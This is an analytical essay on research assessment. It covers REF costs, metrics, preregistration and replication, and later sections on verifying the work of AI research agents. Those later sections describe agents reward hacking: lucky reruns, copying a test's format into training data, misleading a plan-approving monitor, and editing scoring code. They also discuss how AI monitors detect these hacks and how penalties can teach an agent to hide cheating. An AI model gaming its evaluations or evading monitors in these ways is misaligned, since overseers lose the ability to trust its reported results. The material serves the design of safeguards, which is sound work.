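REF 2014 cost about £246 million and REF 2021 about £471 million, according to reviews that the consultancy Technopolis carried out for the funding bodies. Universities bore more than nine-tenths of the cost, mainly as staff time spent choosing outputs and preparing submissions. The later exercise covered more people, but the cost per full-time researcher still rose from about £4,700 to £6,200, before adjusting for inflation. If REF 2021's results guide £2 billion of funding a year for seven years, its cost is about 3.4% of that funding.

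Replacing the panels with metrics would save less than these totals suggest, because universities would still prepare case studies and statements and still spend time trying to raise their scores. Bornmann notes that peer review reaches its limits when evaluators must cover many institutions, which is why national systems add indicators. In 2014, 898 academic panel members assessed 191,150 outputs. If two of them read each output, the average member had to read about 430. A reader can form an opinion of that many papers but probably can't check the analysis in them.

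### Declarations against misusing metrics

Researchers have also tried to change how evaluators use numbers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, published in 2013, asks institutions not to use journal impact factors to judge individual papers or to decide whom to hire, promote or fund. The Leiden Manifesto (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015) sets out ten principles for using metrics. For example, evaluators should adjust for differences between fields, avoid false precision, and let researchers check the data about themselves. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment, which grew out of a 2022 European agreement, goes further. Its members commit to basing assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at the centre, and to abandoning inappropriate uses of the impact factor and h-index.

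Defenders of metrics reply that the alternative has faults too. Giovanni Abramo, in *The forced battle between peer-review and scientometric research assessment* (2024), calls the coalition's approach unsound and argues that indicators can be the better choice for large assessments in the sciences. Waltman and Traag, in *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles* (2020), dispute the common claim that judging a paper by its journal is a statistical error. If a journal's reviewers select carefully, its name reflects their judgement, whereas the citations to one recent paper may be mostly luck. This defence depends on careful reviewing and addresses only accuracy. An accurate measure can still do harm once people's careers depend on it.

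There is little evidence that signing a declaration changes decisions. McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues (2019) examined promotion documents from 129 universities in the United States and Canada and found that 40% of the research-intensive universities mentioned the impact factor or a close equivalent, mostly with approval. This shows how common the practice still was several years after the San Francisco Declaration, but not whether signatories behaved differently. Committee members may also still judge papers by the names of journals after removing the impact factor from their documents. A better test would be to give committees at signatory and non-signatory universities the same applications, changing only the journal names, and compare how much the rankings moved.

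### AI models as judges of research

Expert panels are too slow and expensive to grade everything an AI researcher produces, so developers would like to use AI models as reviewers. A good reviewer must recognise promising work as well as errors. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on this in *TASTE*, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experts had compared. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts in 60% of pairs, against an estimated 77% for humans.

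A model guessing at random on 92 pairs would typically score within about five percentage points of 50%. A model that scored 60% could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 70%. The 60% is also subject to selection bias because it was the best of several scores. If ten models all guessed independently, the best would average about 58%. The result therefore doesn't establish whether any of the models had useful judgement on these pairs, but it makes human-level judgement unlikely.

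Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below it, which could be bad luck or could mean that the model favours something experts dislike. Either way, the newer models were much better at doing research but no better at this kind of judgement.

Using several reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Five independent reviewers who are each right 60% of the time reach the right majority decision in 68% of cases, and if each is right 77% of the time, they do so in 92%. Five copies of one model that are each right 60% of the time and share the same blind spots would still be right only about 60% of the time as a group, even when they all agreed.

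The UK is keeping AI out of the panels' judgement for now. The final REF 2029 rules prohibit panellists from uploading submissions to AI tools or using AI to judge quality (Salmon, *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?*, 2026). Catriona Firth of Research England, one of the funding bodies, called the REF "not the place to experiment" because so much money is at stake (Times Higher Education, *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment*, 2026). Firth expects the main obstacle to be acceptance by policymakers and researchers, since models are quickly getting better at evaluating research. TASTE is a reason to be more cautious about how well models can do this, although it tested proposals, and finished papers offer more to check.

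The ban covers only the panels. Research led by Richard Watermeyer found in 2025 that some universities were already building generative AI tools for their REF work, so panels could have to read AI-polished submissions without AI help.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* uses a simple game to model authors and reviewers who can both take shortcuts. Authors choose between work designed to get accepted and exploratory work, while reviewers choose between careful checking and judging by appearances. Each group gradually moves towards whichever option brings it the greater reward.

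In the main example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Exploratory work costs 0.2 and acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1.

| Author's expected payoff | Careful review | Judging by appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory work | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |
| Acceptance-oriented work | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |

Authors start to gain more from acceptance-oriented work once more than a quarter of reviews rely on appearances. This work also adds to reviewers' workload, and once more than half of authors produce it, reviewers are better off judging by appearances. The community ends up in one of two stable states: either everybody explores and checks carefully, or nobody does and no author or reviewer gains by changing alone.

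The acceptance rate is 65% in both states, so an administrator who counted papers would see no difference. But if an exploratory paper is worth 1 to science and an acceptance-oriented paper 0.6, the value of accepted work per submission is 0.65 in the careful state and 0.39 in the other.

A funder can restore careful work by paying for careful assessment of more than 75% of submissions, or by paying reviewers more than 0.2 for each careful review. A temporary reward can also work, but only if it lasts until enough people have switched to careful work. In one run of the model, 80% of authors and 80% of reviewers began by using the shortcuts. A reward of 0.3 worked if it lasted 43 units of the model's time, but people went back to the shortcuts if it ended sooner.

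These thresholds follow from invented numbers and aren't forecasts. The loss of value is also an assumption. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2, the careless state would be better for science. The model explains why a small reform can fail even when everyone would prefer the careful state.

The ease of producing papers has the most direct bearing on AI researchers. If an author can submit two acceptance-oriented papers in the time needed for one exploratory paper, the two together yield 2 × 0.35, or 0.70, even when every review is careful. The exploratory paper still yields 0.45, so authors do better by switching to acceptance-oriented work, and the careful state is no longer stable.

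### When a panel adds protection

An expert panel is useful when it can judge something that the metric doesn't measure. Experts' guesses of a paper's citations add little to a citation count, but experts can add a lot by judging whether two papers report the same finding, which a count would treat as two. Reviewers of AI research often need more than the paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a test in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in the work of automated research systems. Their accuracy was 53.7% with only the manuscript and 81.5% with files from the research process. Reviewers' criticisms also need to affect the decision. In an experiment cited in the same paper, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, sometimes after raising concerns about their integrity.

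The panel also has to be independent of the researcher. UK panellists work for competing universities, but they leave the room when their own institution's submission is discussed, and their pay doesn't depend on the grades they give. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the AI researcher may accept the same false arguments. If the researcher is trained on that reviewer's scores, it can also learn what the reviewer overlooks. Rewarding ideas by predicted citations has the same problem. A developer can check whether the scores depend on something other than the research by rewriting a report in a different style, or attributing it to a different laboratory, and seeing whether its score changes when the evidence hasn't.

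Finally, the panel has to check claims as fast as agents make them. You et al. define the share of claims that reviewers can check as their capacity divided by the work that the claims require. If reviewers can check 1,000 claims a month and agents make 4,000, three-quarters go unchecked. An AI model that imitates reviewers' scores would score all 4,000 without checking any more of them. You et al. therefore argue that AI should help with the checking itself, for instance by comparing a paper with its code.

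The REF keeps its panels' workload manageable by limiting how much universities can submit. A department can't earn more by publishing 500 papers instead of 100, because the panel reads only 2.5 outputs per researcher. A similar limit would suit AI agents. They could run thousands of experiments but submit only a few results, which would also remove the advantage of submitting twice as many weak papers. But an agent that chooses its best five results from 1,000 will tend to choose lucky ones, so the panel should also read a few that the developer picks at random from the full log.

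Human experts are best placed to decide which agents, methods or findings deserve more resources, because these decisions are few and each one matters. They can't grade every attempt during training. The evidence from TASTE suggests that AI reviewers shouldn't decide alone which research is promising. AI reviewers are more useful for finding specific faults that a person or program can then confirm.

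## Checking results before they earn credit

A reviewer who sees only the finished report can't tell how many other analyses the researcher tried first, so some checks have to begin before the experiment does.

### Plans fixed in advance

*Practical routes to preregistration* describes registered reports, in which authors submit their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. Later changes must be minor and need an editor's permission, though authors may add unplanned analyses. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals have since adopted it.

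*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is hard to believe even without the comparison. If every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, and every study had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, only 80% of the papers would have reported support. More likely, many negative results went unpublished or became positive after flexible analysis. Scheel and colleagues think registered reports plausibly reduce both problems.

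It is less clear how much of the 52-point gap comes from the format, because nobody assigned studies to the two groups at random. Authors may prefer a registered report when they doubt the hypothesis, since the journal will publish a negative result. Some journals also used the format for replications. *Registered Reports* describes a 2013 call for proposals to repeat published studies in social psychology. If researchers chose to repeat findings they doubted, the share of positive results would be low in any format.

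*Preregistration in practice* summarises two other comparisons, which found smaller gaps. Positive results made up 64% of the preregistered papers in one comparison and 79% of the ordinary ones. In the other, the shares were 48% and 66%. Both preregistered sets mixed registered reports with studies whose authors had recorded a plan but had no promise of publication. The promise may therefore lower the share of positive results more than the plan does, although the three comparisons also used different samples of papers.

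Registered reports seem to be at least as good and as original as ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports higher for rigour and overall quality, and about the same for novelty and creativity.

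A plan offers little protection if nobody compares it with the finished paper. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) assessed whether early preregistered psychology studies had kept to their plans, and noted that doing so isn't always feasible. A researcher might drop a measurement because the equipment broke, or because it gave a result they didn't want. Readers need to know what changed and whether the researcher had seen the results before changing it.

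### Freezing an agent's plan

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic is the fullest example of these checks applied to AI researchers. In the study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 trained faults such as sycophancy out of small models.

Before training began, the agent had to write a short paper without results. The paper explained why the method should work, cited at least five earlier works, and gave the training objective as an equation, along with the data and settings. The system then froze the text and attached the result later, so the agent couldn't see a score and then invent a reason for having expected it.

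An AI monitor compared the paper with the agent's code. It rejected the attempt if the code did something materially different from what the paper described, or if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the work. The scoring program ran only the exact code that the monitor had approved. By contrast, reviewers of a registered report approve only a description of the planned study.

However, a registered report also includes the journal's promise to publish whatever the result, which removes the reason to chase a particular one. Chen and colleagues' agents were still competing for the top of a leaderboard. The reported score for each fault was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the plan for the hundredth attempt could draw on the results of the first 99. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that freezing each plan doesn't remove the selection bias from choosing the best attempt.

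### Several tests at once

For each fault, the agents had to improve a model's scores on three to five tests. On each test, the system calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the agent had closed:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before training. An agent that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half of the gap to 1.0. The system then combined the test results using a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root.

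Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another. The ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%. A method that closes 50% on both tests scores 50% by both measures. With the geometric mean, the agent also gains more by improving the weaker result. Raising the 10% to 20% lifts the score from 30% to 42%, while raising the 90% to 100% lifts it only to 32%. If the method closes none of the gap on one test, the score is zero.

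This makes the total sensitive to luck on the weakest test. With two tests, a lucky 4% instead of 1% on the weaker one doubles the total. But the tests need to be varied. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

A method can also improve a model's scores on all the safety tests while damaging its other abilities. The system therefore tested each model's general knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions, and disqualified a method if any of these scores fell so far that the 95% confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 percentage points to count.

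All ten reported methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Every method still passed the check, because each drop on its own was small enough to be chance. It is much harder to put drops in all ten down to chance, even though some of the methods shared a starting model. Another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), more cautiously describes general ability as "largely" preserved. Testing with four times as many questions would roughly halve the drop needed to fail a method.

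### Hidden tests

Examiners keep questions secret so that pupils have to learn the subject. Most research can't be tested this way, because nobody knows the answers yet. Machine learning is an exception, since a competition's organisers can hold back some of the data and use it to rank entrants at the end.

Chen and colleagues hid one test for each fault from the agents. The test's files belonged to a separate user account, where the agents' programs couldn't read them, and the agents never learned which test was hidden. Each hidden test covered the same kind of fault in a different setting. For example, some agents trained models to ignore malicious instructions planted in a text, and the hidden test checked whether those models also ignored such instructions while using software tools.

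The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 1,000 times.

Some of the hidden tests were very similar to the visible ones. For power seeking, for example, the hidden and visible tests used text adventure games from the same collection. A trick that worked throughout the collection would have passed the hidden test too, much as some of the agents' shortcuts in the weak-to-strong experiment worked on questions from other sources.

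A hidden test also loses some of its value each time somebody uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues used it to decide which of the leading methods to study further, so the chosen method's hidden score was the best of several. They therefore ran a final audit that had played no part in the choice. A tool called Petri had one AI model invent conversations to provoke the fault and another grade the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault and length of conversation. The auditor and the judge were both Claude models, like the agents, so they may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

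Somebody also has to check the test itself. Li and colleagues asked an agent to write tests for other agents, and had AI reviewers look for defects. In one case the answers had leaked into files that the test-takers could read. Nobody could have distinguished the leak from an easy test by the high scores alone. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand before they accepted a test.

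### Repeating the work

A hidden test can show that one program works on new data. Repeating the work shows whether somebody else, starting from the same claim, gets the same result.

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) repeated work from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Each new study used either newly collected data or existing data that the original had not used. Reviewers approved the plans in advance, and the typical study had more than a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

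| Result of the repeated study | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Significant, same pattern as the original | 49.3% |
| Significant, opposite pattern | 9.7% |
| Not significant | 40.4% |

Of the 274 individual claims, 55.1% held up. The median effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10, so it explained 1% of the variation in an outcome rather than about 6%.

These figures don't mean that half of the papers were wrong. Tyner and colleagues repeated only positive results, some of which were bound to be due to chance, and a repeat can be badly designed or differ from the original in some way that matters. The success rate also depended on how success was defined, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions. The researchers drew 1,500 eligible papers at random but completed repeats only where they could find the people and resources, which may have favoured studies that are easy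 to run.

### Who earns credit for a failed replication?

Tyner and colleagues describe a research culture that rewards novel findings and discourages people from correcting errors. A scientist who spends a year showing that a colleague's result doesn't hold up may get little reward for it. Rewarding failed replications creates a new way to game the system, even though it seems like the obvious remedy.

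Suppose the original claim is true, and a replicator gets a reward of 1 for failing to confirm it. The replicator would earn 0.01 on average by running a large study with a 99% chance of detecting the effect, but 0.80 by running one so small that it has only a 20% chance, so the replicator does best by running a bad study. Rewarding only successful replications gives the replicator a reason to try several analyses until one agrees with the original.

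When the original claim is that there is no effect, a replication can count as successful simply because it failed to find one. *Replication of null results* points out that researchers can almost always "confirm" such a claim by using a small enough sample.

It is safer to approve a study's plan and size first, then give the same reward whatever the study finds. A developer who uses agents as replicators can also include some claims they already know to be true or false and reward the agents for telling them apart, so that an agent that always agreed or always disagreed would do badly.

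### Training an AI to replicate research

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 well-known papers into 310 tasks. Each task removed one results figure from a paper and gave an agent one hour on a seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce it. The agent often had to design a smaller experiment that tested the same claim.

Their trained agent, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters and directs OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5, which writes the code. The judge, also GPT-5.5, could read the agent's full record, rerun its code and see the missing figure. It preferred Faraday's work to that of both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of machine learning tasks like those Faraday was trained on, and on 60% of tasks from other sciences. Falck and colleagues also collected 117 rankings from human experts, who agreed that Faraday was better in cases where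 the judge had favored it.

The judge averaged scores for five things: how closely the new figure matched the original, how well the work supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it behaved honestly. The first two favour results that agree with the paper. If the paper is wrong, a perfect and honest replication might get 0 for those two and 1 for the others, for an average of 0.6. An agent that adjusted the experiment until the published figure appeared might lose half a point each for method and honesty, get 1 for the rest, and average 0.8.

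Matching a figure isn't the same as replicating a finding, so Falck and colleagues hid the figure from the model that wrote the scoring guide. This was meant to keep the guide focused on the claim rather than on details of the graph. Most well-known papers may be right, so an agent trained only on them would usually be correct to agree and would get little practice at reporting that a claim has failed. The developer could add papers with deliberately altered claims and give full marks for finding that those claims don't hold.

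### What counts as independent

An agent can rerun its own program with new random numbers to find out whether the first result was lucky, but this won't reveal a bug, because every run has the same one. Asking another agent to rebuild the method from the written plan, without seeing the code, tests much more.

The second agent should preferably use a different model. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) warns that agents that look separate may share training data and systematic errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence. It suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and model families, and recording each reviewer's verdict before they see the others'. Faraday's work would have failed this test because the same model wrote its code and judged the result.

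Another useful check is to repeat the work under different conditions. Chen and colleagues applied the agents' methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals, and the improvements remained. Improvements that depended on some quirk of the small models would probably have disappeared.

### Audits and penalties

An audit examines how a researcher got a result, usually after the work is finished. Since auditors can't look at everything, they often rely on the threat of a penalty. Suppose a researcher gains 1 by cheating and has a 10% chance of being caught. If caught, the researcher gets no gain and pays a penalty L. Cheating is worth

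0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × L

on average, which is negative only if L is greater than 9. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty only has to exceed 1, and with a 1% chance it has to exceed 99.

A scientist's career can be worth far more than nine times the benefit of one false paper, so even rare audits may deter cheating. This assumes that the cheat cares about future income and reputation and expects to lose them if caught, but an AI agent may have neither. Törnberg notes that people can copy or replace agents, which makes sanctions harder to enforce, and argues that the people or organisations who run agents should be accountable for them. Fining the developer may work even if the agent has nothing to lose.

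In reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when an audit detects cheating, but this may teach the agent to hide its cheating. Suppose undetected cheating adds 1 to the reward and detected cheating subtracts 20. Cheating with a 10% chance of detection then adds 0.9 − 2, or −1.1, on average, so it should become rarer. A better-hidden version with a 2% chance of detection adds 0.98 − 0.4, or 0.58. If honest work adds nothing, training will reinforce the hidden version whenever the agent tries it. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the audit's findings out of the reward and using them to withhold credit from the result and repair the flaw that the agent exploited.

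Without deterrence, an audit removes only the bad results it finds, so auditors have to check many more results. The model by You and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many. If errors in unchecked scores vary as much as the true value of the work, reviewers have to check at least 52% of claims to keep the correlation between score and true value at 0.9. If the variance of the errors is four times as large, they have to check 76%.

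### How well AI models find cheating

The log of a research project can be too long for a person to read. In October 2026, Li and colleagues released HackBench, a collection of 169 logs, each containing reward hacking, from AI research agents. A typical log has 264 commands, only one of which is a hack, and over a million characters. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 12 hours to finish it.

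In 41 of the logs, the agents hacked the reward on their own. Li and colleagues made the other 128 by inserting hacks into logs of honest work and changing the later output to match. One kind of hack edits the scoring program so that it keeps the best of several runs instead of their average.

Eight AI models read the logs and flagged suspected hacking commands. In the table, recall is the share of hacking commands that a model flagged, and precision is the share of its flagged commands that were hacks. The F1 score combines the two for each log before averaging, so it can be lower than both.

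| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 73 | 65 |
| Muse Wonder | 68 | 65 | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 69 | 53 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 54 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59 | 55 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 58 | 51 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45 | 38 | 39 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 33 | 32 |

Even the best model missed more than a quarter of the hacking commands. Finding them takes knowledge of the task. Li and colleagues cite an earlier case in which agents competed to train a small language model quickly, and some stopped training as soon as the model reached the required score. The person who ran the competition had to separate these fragile gains from real improvements.

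HackBench doesn't measure how often a model accuses an honest agent, because it includes no logs of purely honest work. This matters when cheating is rare. If 24 of 1,000 projects involve cheating, and a monitor catches 73% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones, it will flag about 18 cheating projects and 49 honest ones. Only about a quarter of its accusations will be right, so somebody still has to examine the flagged logs before withholding credit.

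The collection may also leave out the hacks that are hardest to find. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to pick out likely cases of natural hacking before people checked them, so any cases it overlooked are probably missing.

### Cheating in the August study

After each run, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' logs, including their reasoning, and then review each suspicious case in full. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%.

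In 26 of the 39 attempts, the agent reran the same model hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents wrote training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight they tried to mislead the monitor that approved their plans. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

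Rerunning a model was cheating only because the leaderboard rewarded the best score. The higher of two equally noisy scores is on average about 0.56 standard deviations too high. If the leaderboard had averaged all of a model's runs, a rerun would have made the score more accurate, and the agents would have been doing useful replication. Averaging is a better remedy than catching the agents, because it removes the reason to cheat.

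The 2.4% doesn't include cheating that the monitor missed. Claude Opus 4.8 found 55% of the hacking commands in HackBench. If it also found 55% of the cheating attempts here, the real number would be about 71, or 4.4%. This is only a rough estimate, because the hacks were different and the monitor needed to notice just one suspicious step to flag an attempt.

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's attempts to misbehave still tend to appear in its reasoning. It warns that this might not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The low rate is therefore weak evidence about agents that do try hard to avoid it.

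### A checklist for one result

If an agent reports that a new method trains a small language model 10% faster, the developer could run the checks below in order, stopping if the result fails one. The developer should also audit a few results at random, including some that earned nothing, because agents may be learning to cheat before any of them succeeds at it. The costs are based on the 25-minute training runs from the earlier example and Chen and colleagues' rates of about $4 an hour for an agent, excluding the processor, and $150 an hour for a human researcher.

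| Check | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the plan and code before the run, and compare the two | A few minutes of an AI model's time per attempt | How many other plans the agent tried |
| 2. Score several tests together, and check for damage to other abilities | Extra test questions, especially to detect small losses | Damage that nobody thought to measure |
| 3. Run a hidden test once | Building a new test when repeated use has worn out the old one | Shortcuts that also work on the hidden test |
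| 4. Run the method five more times and average the new results | About two hours of computing | Bugs, which every run shares |
| 5. Have a different model rebuild the method from the plan | About $40 for ten hours of work, plus computing | Mistakes in the plan, and errors that both models make |
| 6. Audit the full log | About $1,800 for a person to read a million characters, or much less for an AI model | Anything missing from the log, and hacks that the auditor doesn't recognise |
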